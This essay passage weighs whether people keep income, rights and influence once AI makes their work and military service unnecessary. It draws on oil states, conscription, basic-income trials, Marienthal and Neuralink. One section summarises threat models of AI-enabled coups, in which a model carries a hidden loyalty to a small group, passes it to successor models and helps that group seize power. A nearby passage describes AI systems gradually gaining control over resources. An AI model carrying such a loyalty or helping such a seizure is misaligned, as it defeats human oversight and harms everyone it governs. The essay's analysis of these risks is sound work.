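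They conclude that Norway's path is narrow. That is true for the world as a whole, but this evidence is fairly encouraging for countries that are solid democracies before the AI money arrives. A better reason for caution is that Norway's people have never been close to fully redundant. About 70 per cent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country needs its nurses and engineers and conscripts both men and women. No oil state has managed without human workers, soldiers and officials, even if it hires many of them from abroad. The research therefore covers cases where one tie between rulers and people weakened, but none where all of them disappeared.

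### Soldiers, voters and taxes on the rich

Independent Media Institute's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* (2026) makes a historical version of the tax argument. It claims that states with a broad tax base tend to spread power widely, while those that live on war booty, royal estates or slave labour tend to concentrate it. A slave economy depends completely on human work, yet enslaved workers have almost no influence. Being needed therefore helps people only if they can refuse to work, which depends partly on who has the weapons.

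Drago and Laine take an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out, and economic inequality fell.

MacInnes and colleagues generalize this into a model in which states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive competition with other states. A new technology might make it possible to treat people better than ever and still leave them worse off, because it makes a harsher arrangement more competitive. If an army of drones beats an army of citizens, a country that prefers citizens may have to switch to drones to survive.

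In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. They argued that promising to spend more on the poor would not have been enough, because the poor would lose their power to enforce the promise once the unrest ended. The vote was a more credible concession because it gave them a say over future taxes. The riots and protests before Britain's voting reforms of 1832 and 1867 fit this explanation, although historians also credit party rivalry and changing ideas about who deserved a vote.

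The theory has opposing implications for AI. If machines make revolution hopeless, elites have no reason to grant new rights. But existing voting rights might survive, because in this theory the vote was meant to keep working after the threat of revolution had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work also covers the reverse case, in which elites stage a coup because they would lose more under democracy than by staging one.

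The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes on the rich in twenty countries over two centuries. They found that mass war raised these taxes, while extending the vote did little by itself. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and countries that fought the First World War with large conscript armies increased their top rates much more than countries that stayed out. Scheve and Stasavage think this happened because people felt it was unfair to conscript the poor to fight without also taxing the rich more heavily.

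With Massimiliano Onorato, they also traced the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century by transporting soldiers and their food. In the late twentieth century, long-range precision weapons made such armies less useful. Soldiers have already lost some of their strategic role to machines, so their case is a partial test of what happens to people after such a loss.

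Nobody in the United States lost the vote when the draft ended in 1973, but the top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. Switzerland gave women the vote in federal elections only in 1971, and it had never conscripted them. These cases suggest that redistribution may fade more easily than political rights once a state needs fewer soldiers. The evidence is weak, because tax rates fell for many reasons and the economy still needed nearly everyone's work. Mass armies also never guaranteed rights. The Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of soldiers and did not let them choose their government.

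### Forces that cannot refuse orders

Even a small professional army is made up of people who sometimes disobey. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways that a government's reliance on human soldiers and police protects people. The government can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse a particular order. Automated forces would weaken both protections. A ruler who replaced ten thousand guards with drones would no longer have to keep most of the guards loyal, and would have to worry mainly about the few people who can change the drones' software.

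In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers. AI that could do those people's jobs would let a very small group seize power without them.

A sitting head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, then order those systems to ignore a court or an election result. Less visibly, someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys, and the model might pass that loyalty on if it helped build its successors. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into other people's military systems.

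All of this could happen without a machine-run economy. An army could become fully automated while hospitals and building sites still employed millions of people. Those workers could strike and make the country hard to run, but they would have no soldiers on their side. People might lose their military importance decades before their economic value, so the third step of the redundancy argument could come true before the first.

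The same report proposes that developers train military and government systems to refuse illegal orders, as good soldiers do. It also proposes that governments require several independent people to approve important commands, give courts and legislatures their own capable AI, and have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. These measures would replace people's power to refuse orders with safeguards that somebody designs. They could work better than human conscience, which has often failed, but they have to be in place before anyone is strong enough to block them.

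### Why people might keep their influence

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that people need economic value to have influence. Most no longer work and few could fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. British governments have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent, presumably because pensioners vote in large numbers. People who are too ill to ever work also have votes and legal rights.

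If everyone lived on transfers, an even larger majority would want the payments to continue than supports pensions today, even though pensioners depend on workers who are their children and expect to grow old themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities called A-corps to hold AI agents' assets, relies on this kind of protection when it considers gradual disempowerment, arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

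A majority can outvote any minority, however rich, as long as ministers who lose an election have to leave office. At present they leave partly because officials, police and soldiers would stop obeying them if they stayed. The example of pensioners comes from countries that still have human officials, police and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen without them. Machines could also enforce election results, so the vote may be safe if voters secure control of such machines in time.

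A second reply is that AI may do what its owners want. If it does, it is hard to see how owners who want to stay in charge would gradually lose control. They could ask their AI to warn them about the danger and help them negotiate with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar for ordinary citizens, in the form of AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and keep pace with events.

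However, they deny that obedience is enough, because each system could follow its instructions while the whole economy moved away from what people need. *How to Count AIs* gives a small example. The owner of a successful A-corp might find it profitable to pay its AI a salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. Each owner would gain, but control over resources would gradually pass to the machines.

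Under this reply, owners would also be better protected than everyone else. An army that obeys its commander perfectly keeps a human in control, but a coup requires the same obedience. In a LessWrong comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objected instead that AI able to run the whole economy would already be too dangerous to control. In that case, it would hardly matter whom the government needed.

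Institutions can also outlive the conditions that produced them, as democracy in Norway survived the arrival of oil. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and governments change slowly, but think incentives eventually reshape them. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed nearly all societies towards hierarchy and that industry later pushed them towards educated workforces and greater freedom. Changes on that scale usually took many generations, so people alive when machines take over might keep their rights for life.

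However, people's political power may survive only in form. The British monarch still assents to every Act of Parliament but has not refused one since 1708. Voters could similarly keep choosing ministers who sign whatever their AI advisers have drafted.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out resistance. In their scenario, each loss of influence makes the next one easier. But societies react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, workers who believed that machines would make them redundant might strike, or elect a government that restricts AI, years before any machine could replace them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI.

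This is a good criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because Jedlička expects serious conflict, and conflict gives governments a reason to automate their forces. He also uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decline to walk through. But in MacInnes and colleagues' model, a country that refuses a technology may lose to one that adopts it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can still intervene, but think limits on AI will need international coordination to last.

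Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of the worst outcome substantial, while Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very damaging. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way ever to get it back. A country that had let machines run everything for fifty years would not meet the second condition if its citizens could still vote to change that and have the vote obeyed, but a country might meet it within a week if a single family controlled its automated army.

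## Living as dependants: income, legal protection and daily life

Most people live on their own wages or a family member's, and governments fund pensions and benefits largely by taxing other people's work. If machines did all the work, these incomes would all shrink at the same time. Dependants would have to live on income from capital, whether they owned the capital or a government collected some of the income for them.

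### Living on capital

Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year and a woman needs £10,000 a year to live (both figures are invented). If she owns £50,000 in shares, she can spend £10,000 a year for ever. If she owns £20,000, she earns only £4,000 in the first year, has to sell shares to cover the rest, and runs out of money in the third. She can't replace the money by working, because nobody will pay for her work.

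Philip Trammell, the economist who disagreed with Imas about human services, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that this applies to families too. If one generation spent the fortune, its heirs could never recover. Trammell and Patel think governments might even have to limit how fast people spend their savings.

Many people would have no wealth to limit. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Of the publicly traded shares that American households held in 2023, the richest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of what a homeowner pays for is the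 building and its location near other people, neither of which a solar farm needs.

A family probably could not live on the earnings of a single robot, even one that could accept an instruction as general as "earn a living", as Moravec expected. If anyone can buy such a robot, competition will push its earnings down to the normal return on capital. At a 20 per cent return, a $30,000 robot would bring in $6,000 a year.

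Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth always tends to concentrate, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. When the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the tools would end this correction. Without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the transition happened and saved the most afterwards, or to their heirs.

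Poor countries would be in a similar position. They have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by importing machinery that makes their workers more productive, but this would stop working if labour added little. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half in South Africa. A country with little capital to tax would have to rely on the generosity of countries that had it.

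Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that labour's share of income can fall a long way without reaching zero. For it to reach zero, machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour for ever. Capital can keep growing like that only if its return stays above what savers demand, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent after depreciation, however much capital there is. A shortage of land could push the return below that level. So could rapid technical progress, because a chip that will be obsolete in a year has to earn back its cost quickly.

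This criticism of the prediction is fair, but it offers limited comfort to people without capital. If labour's share of income fell from 60 per cent to 20, the economy would still need some workers, but many others could earn too little to live on.

Abundance alone wouldn't make ownership irrelevant. Farms already grow enough food for everyone, yet people still go hungry because they can't pay for it. *AI and the Human Condition*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues instead that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it makes little difference who owns the robots. It also questions whether today's property law would survive such powerful AI. That doubt is more convincing, and it means that people who plan to live on shares could lose that income.

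### Living on public money

In 2018, Korinek listed three policies for a world in which people and machines compete for resources in fixed supply. A government could pay everyone a subsistence income. It could reserve land and energy for humans, as he and Stiglitz had proposed. Or it could steer technological progress to help people.

Cash is the easiest to administer, but its value depends on prices. If machine operators double the price of farmland, a payment that used to cover food may no longer do so. Reserved land stays useful whatever happens to prices, though somebody still has to farm it. Steering technology could mean taxing robots so that firms invest in tools for workers instead, but this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, think a government could still encourage inventions that make human necessities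 cheaper. A way to grow food on less land, for example, would lower the income people need.

Finding something to tax once wages have gone would probably be a bigger obstacle to a guaranteed income than its cost. Paying $1,000 a month to each of 340 million Americans would take about 14 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, or 1.4 per cent if machines made the economy ten times larger and prices stayed the same.

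Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption as long as people consume most of what the economy produces. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as taking 20 per cent of their wages and existing wealth, because £100 then buys only £80 worth of goods. It doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Governments could tax AI services in the same way when households buy them, while exempting businesses. At this stage, a tax on computers or robots would discourage firms from building them, but a tax on land or radio spectrum wouldn't reduce the supply.

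Consumption taxes would raise too little if AI systems came to own most capital and used its output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting trees that keep growing. In a simplified form of their model,

people's income = τ × R × K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × R × K

where K is the capital the AI owns, R is what each unit of it has become by the end of the year after the AI has used some for itself, and τ is the tax rate. If people value next year's consumption at 96 per cent of this year's, the best rate in the simplest version is 1 − 0.96, or 4 per cent. In a variant where people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later, it is about 11 per cent.

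Say K is 100 and R is 1.2. A 4 per cent tax gives people 4.8 in the first year, and the capital grows by 15.2 per cent. An 11 per cent tax gives them 13.2, but the capital grows by only 6.8 per cent. After 14 years, the lower tax pays them more each year. A rate above about 17 per cent would shrink both the capital and everyone's income.

In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate doesn't depend on the AI's preferences, partly because the AI doesn't respond to the tax by changing its behaviour, moving its capital or refusing to pay. The rate is therefore useful only if a government can collect tax from an entity that owns the whole economy.

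Trammell and Patel want a progressive, global tax on capital, though they accept that it would slow growth. A flat consumption tax could fund an income for everyone, but it would leave ownership as concentrated as before, and they care about who holds power as well as who can buy food. They would tax large inheritances especially, because people seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend themselves. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

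If a country taxed capital, the capital could leave much faster than it can today. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so he puts all new investment into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of his capital after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but in less than a year if it earns 100 per cent. The country that attracted the capital might also outgrow all the others, which would then struggle to punish it for keeping taxes low.

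Economic Forces argues that a capital tax would hurt workers during the transition, and this criticism seems right. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax and the tax takes half of the return, nobody will build a machine that earns less than 8 per cent. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. A capital tax makes more sense once few people live on wages, but by then the owners may be powerful enough to block it. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, places the coming changes alongside the creation of the welfare state and the modern income tax, and notes that such reforms followed major economic shifts, sometimes after a delay.

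Public ownership could avoid some of this delay. A government could buy shares in AI companies now through a sovereign wealth fund, or give shares to every citizen, a policy known as universal basic capital. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Korinek and Lockwood regard public shareholdings as insurance, because the shares should pay well if AI replaces most workers and wage tax revenue disappears. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn little, but governments can still tax wages. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, in which they promise to share exceptionally large profits, but these are voluntary.

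### A shrinking share of a growing economy

People could own almost everything at the start and still lose their majority. Suppose they own 90 per cent of all wealth and machine-run firms that belong to nobody own the other 10 per cent. All capital earns 20 per cent a year. The firms reinvest everything, while people consume 2 per cent of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows by only 18 per cent. The ratio of human wealth to the firms' wealth after t years is

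9 × e^(−0.02t)

This ratio halves about every 35 years. After about 110 years it reaches 1, so people own half of everything, and after another 110 they own a tenth. (If returns arrive once a year instead of continuously, the ratio halves every 41 years and people own half after 131.)

The law already allows something close to firms that belong to nobody. American charitable foundations have no owners and usually need to spend only 5 per cent of their assets each year. If capital earned 20 per cent a year, they could obey this rule and still grow by 15 per cent.

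During those 110 years, people's wealth and consumption would also grow nearly 400-million-fold. Their falling share wouldn't make them poorer in anything machines can keep making more of. If a household has as many clothes, medicines and robot servants as it wants, it loses nothing when a machine-run firm acquires a thousand times as many robots.

Land and energy are different. If everyone bid for land in proportion to their wealth, people could afford 90 per cent of it at first, 50 per cent after 110 years and 10 per cent after 220. If people needed 1 per cent of the land to live, they would run short after about 340 years. They could delay this by refusing to sell land they already owned, as Korinek's reservation would require.

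Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to keep earning a small share of income for a long time, then presumably nearly all of it once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. That could happen fairly soon. If the economy and its energy use both grew by 20 per cent a year, in about 50 years energy use would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People would still own more than three-quarters of all wealth at that point. More efficient machines or factories in space could delay the shortage, so 50 years isn't a forecast, but people could run into physical limits while they still owned most of the wealth.

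People's share of wealth would fall faster if they also earned lower returns than the firms. If they earned 15 per cent while the firms earned 20, their share would fall to half in about 31 years. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay posted online, questions whether humanity could live well as "a rentier class". It argues, according to a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that AIs know more about them than people do, and that no index fund can buy them all. The share of American corporate capital in private companies, which most small investors can't buy into, has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

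A modest tax could stop the decline in the original example. If the firms paid 1.8 per cent of their wealth each year into a fund that people owned, and the fund reinvested it, the wealth of both firms and people would grow by 18.2 per cent a year and people would keep their 90 per cent share. People could also consume less, but those with little capital couldn't cut back much.

### Why anyone would keep paying

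People who argue that dependants can be safe usually cite retired people as evidence. Workers could easily overpower them and take their savings, but most retired people don't fear this, because the law protects their property along with everyone else's.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, which he calls ems. In his scenario, almost all humans have to retire. Those with land or shares become rich, because the economy doubles every month or so, while those with no assets, insurance or charity may starve. Hanson expects the ems to leave human property alone, because they rely on the same laws to protect their own. But the scenario lasts only a year or two of ordinary time before something else replaces it, so property rights have to survive very fast change, but only for that short period.

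The argument works best if nobody can take human property without endangering everyone else's. Assadi made a similar point about AIs that depend on capital markets. But governments have often robbed one group while protecting the rest. The United States forced Native Americans off their land in the 1830s, and investors continued to trust American property law. Britain's landed aristocracy, by contrast, lost most of its political power over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but some families still own large parts of London.

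The aristocrats had relatives and friends among the people who replaced them in power, just as pensioners have children among the workers. AI systems wouldn't have these reasons to protect human property unless someone gave them similar ones.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein try to show that AIs could have a selfish reason for peace. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Both therefore attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

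The proposal to give AIs property rights would let humans and AIs trade. If trade raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 5, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But if people become redundant and trade with them adds only 0.5 for the AIs, peace is worth 3.5 to the AIs and attacking is worth 4. The proposal therefore works best while people still have something to offer, and it would have to build habits or institutions that outlast that period.

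In Moravec's scenario, retired humans rely on the vote and on law-abiding robot companies, not on trade. Geoffrey Hinton instead wants to make AI care about people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building AI with something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He thought most such AIs would not want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

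This answers the problem of enforcement, because a mother doesn't need a contract to care for her baby. But Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI. A mother also overrules her child for its own good, and expects it to grow up and leave home. Human dependants would never become independent, so a motherly AI might keep them alive and comfortable while making all their important decisions. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's approach and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

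Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power even without being useful, because the ability to destroy things can also give them a say. They compare the balance of power to physical fitness. People started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit, and a society could likewise deliberately maintain a balance of power that used to come from work.

A comment under the essay, apparently by someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives two good reasons for doubt. Biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. And if people could threaten the state, it would have a reason to restrict them or reduce their numbers.

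Alaska shows that a payment can be vulnerable even when its recipients can vote. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016, with oil revenue low, the governor cut the dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018, voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature didn't return to the formula in the following years.

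On the other hand, the dividend has survived for more than four decades. Most of the money cut from it kept public services running without new taxes, which also benefited residents. But Alaskans could afford to lose $1,000 because most of them had jobs.

### Income without work

If the payments continued, dependants would still have to adjust to living without work. They would need to manage money they couldn't replace. Young people would depend on their parents or the state for much longer, because they couldn't build up savings from wages. People would also have to find other ways to structure their days and earn respect.

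The largest American trial of a guaranteed income found that cash alone doesn't change people's lives very much. OpenResearch, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were between 21 and 40, had low incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues report that people who received the $1,000 payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and that their labour force participation was two percentage points lower. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and didn't find better jobs. A companion health study found that participants felt less stressed and had more reliable access to food in the first year, but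 these gains then faded.

Alaska's dividend has had even less effect on work. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar employment trends before 1982. They found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but increased the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Total employment may have held steady because people spent the money locally, which created jobs that made up for any work recipients gave up.

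These results are evidence against the common worry that people stop working as soon as somebody gives them money. They are of little use for predicting life in a society where no one will pay for human work, because the recipients could still get jobs, most of the people around them worked, and neither payment was enough for most people to live on.

An experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh comes closer, because it separated work from the money it pays. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues divided 745 people into three groups. One received a weekly payment, another received a job that paid about the same amount, and the third received neither. The job improved mental well-being much more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But the refugees had very little to do and generally weren't allowed to take jobs outside the camps,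 so people with more freedom might find it easier to replace work with something else.

The best-known study of a community without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. The team collected diaries of how people spent their time, visited families, recorded what they ate and timed how fast people walked down the main street.

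The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. People also became less active in politics and clubs. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. When the researchers asked the men to describe their day, many could remember only a few events. Women had also lost jobs, but they still had cooking, children and housework to structure their days.

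Poverty explains some of this. The families the researchers classed as unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, compared with 19 for the most apathetic. So we can't tell how the villagers would have fared if they had lost their jobs but kept their full pay. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a fixed timetable, regular contact with others, a shared purpose, status and something to do. Money doesn't replace any of these, although a choir or a football club can provide most of them.

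Retirement is a better test of life without work on a decent income, and the findings on health are mixed. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent immediately after they turn 62, when they can first claim a state pension and many stop working. Other studies find that retirement improves people's health or makes no difference. The effect may depend on whether people leave a dangerous or exhausting job or one they enjoy.

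Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their days probably changed very little, since they had no job before or after, but they became much more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job showed no such change. This is probably because society expects an unemployed person of 58, but not a pensioner, to look for work.

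This is probably the most encouraging evidence for dependants, because it suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social expectation that could disappear if nobody had a job. But pensioners can also look back on decades of useful work, unlike someone who had never been needed.

### Would anyone miss us?

Restrepo thinks people would lose something even if everyone had a good income. Work has given them the sense that their efforts made society better off and that others would miss them if they stopped, but nobody would miss them in the AGI economy he describes.

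The loss of being needed at work may be smaller than it sounds. Most workers today could leave with little effect on the economy, because their employers would replace them within weeks. The people who would miss them are mostly their families, friends and colleagues, and a machine-run economy doesn't change that by itself. Still, a nurse who knows that another person could do her job also knows that a person has to do it, which would no longer be true if a machine could do it just as well.

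In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most work is bad for people and getting worse, so they should welcome its end rather than try to keep their jobs. He worries more that machines will cut the connection between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. If AI cures diseases and makes the discoveries, people will benefit without having contributed.

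Danaher considers two responses. People could try to keep up with the machines by merging with them, or they could leave the important problems to machines and devote themselves to games, crafts and communities of their own design. He prefers the second. He follows the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A climber could take a helicopter to the summit, but she values the climb because it is difficult, and a better climbing robot doesn't make it easier for her.

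Chess supports his view, because more people play it than ever even though computers have beaten the best humans for decades. But free time doesn't automatically lead to play. The unemployed men in Marienthal had plenty of time for games and hobbies, yet they were apathetic. They were also poor and hoping for work, so their apathy doesn't show that well-fed people would respond in the same way.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which most of what they do in their free time becomes pointless too. There would be no practical reason to go running if a pill kept you just as fit, or to practise the piano if a machine could put the skill into your brain. Even raising children would be harder to justify if a robot could do it better.

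Bostrom argues that life could still be good even if people had no practical need to do anything. They could feel far greater pleasure than they do now, appreciate beauty and truth, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. Some tasks might still need a particular person. If a man's grandmother wants him to visit, a robot that looks and talks exactly like him wouldn't satisfy her, because she wants to see her grandson.

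This part of Bostrom's answer best addresses Restrepo's worry, because the grandmother would miss him. But it depends on people continuing to want one another's company. If they came to prefer machine companions, as some already seem to, a person could lose this kind of importance too, and a guaranteed income would not replace it.

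## Ways of integrating with machines, and how far each has come

Danaher considered merging with machines but preferred a life of games. Several people who build AI or brain implants would rather merge. Some expect it to keep people competitive, while others hope it will keep AI aligned with human aims or think nobody will be able to refuse it.

### Why its advocates want to merge

Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. At a summit in Dubai the next year, he argued that people would need to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant, and that the main obstacle was bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries each second. He said computers can exchange a trillion bits a second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. If he is right, people are falling behind because their thoughts reach machines too slowly, and a brain implant could fix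 that.

Musk has also presented a faster connection as a safety measure. He argues that for an AI that thinks in fractions of a second, talking to a person might be like talking to a tree, which would make it hard for the AI to act on what people want.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny robots to connect the outer layer of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045. He expects AI to become part of us, so he hardly treats it as a competitor.

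OpenAI's Sam Altman, in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, was mainly worried about conflict. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, he reasoned, so it would be better to have one team whose members care about each other. He thought people would either work out a successful merge or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one.)

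Altman's argument requires only that merging makes the AI care about the merged people, whether or not they are useful. But it applies only to AIs that merge with people. An AI that stayed separate could still compete with all the merged people and AIs.

He also wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. His phone example makes merging less appealing, because the phone is in charge. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 post with his gentler statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them.

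D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, told the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver that people will end up with brain chips even if they dislike the idea now. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he predicted that a person's colleague will get one first, and that the person will hold out for a while, as people did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with."

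That prediction describes an arms race, which can leave everyone involved worse off. Suppose two lawyers each win half their cases against each other. One gets a brain chip and starts winning 70 per cent, so the other gets one too. Each then wins half again, but both have had brain surgery. Phoenix may be right that neither could refuse, but it doesn't follow that either would be better off or that clients would keep hiring lawyers.

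### AI tools and agents

The shallowest form of integration requires no surgery: a person types or speaks an instruction, and an AI system returns text, code or a finished piece of work. Altman thought that becoming very close friends with a chatbot could count as merging. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that people who have intimate relationships with AI haven't merged with it, which seems right in the ordinary sense of "merge".

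Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay, makes a better argument for taking this form seriously by comparing AI to writing. Before people could write, they had no way to look back at their earlier thoughts, so long chains of reasoning must have been very hard to build. Writing changed how people think without surgery. The essay predicts that everyone will soon have an expert assistant, then the equivalent of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. Goals, charisma and connections would then limit what a person achieved more than technical skills would.

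Using AI tools is the only form of integration with good evidence that it helps healthy people. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did short writing tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent better. Programmers have gained more since then, although Demirer and colleagues found that much of the extra code never becomes released software.

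The main obstacle is the person's time. Someone with a thousand assistants would need nearly 17 hours a day to answer one daily question from each, at a minute per answer. She could let them settle most questions themselves, but then they would make more of the decisions.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Neuralink's implant reads them. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the user tries to move a hand, neurons fire and the electrodes pick up the pulses. Software trained on the user's earlier attempts then turns the pattern into a cursor movement or a click.

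In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's post, Ashlee Vance quotes him on how redundant he felt before the implant: "I just draw in resources," he said, "and give nothing out." Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page now quotes him as saying that he found work through the device.

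So an interface can make somebody economically useful again. But it did this for Arbaugh by improving his ability to use a computer, an ability most workers already have. The implant sends his intended movements to a computer, and the AI stays outside his head, so Vance exaggerates when he describes Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by late November. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company that month to start its first pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. Musk had announced at the end of 2025 that high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery would start in 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Elon Musk*),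 but a little over 30 participants is still far from high volume.

The early hardware was unreliable. Threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain and left only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes working. In the second patient, 39 per cent worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious side effects.

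Brain signals also drift from day to day, which can make a decoder less accurate. Participants had to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, which cut this to about 10 minutes a week for some users.

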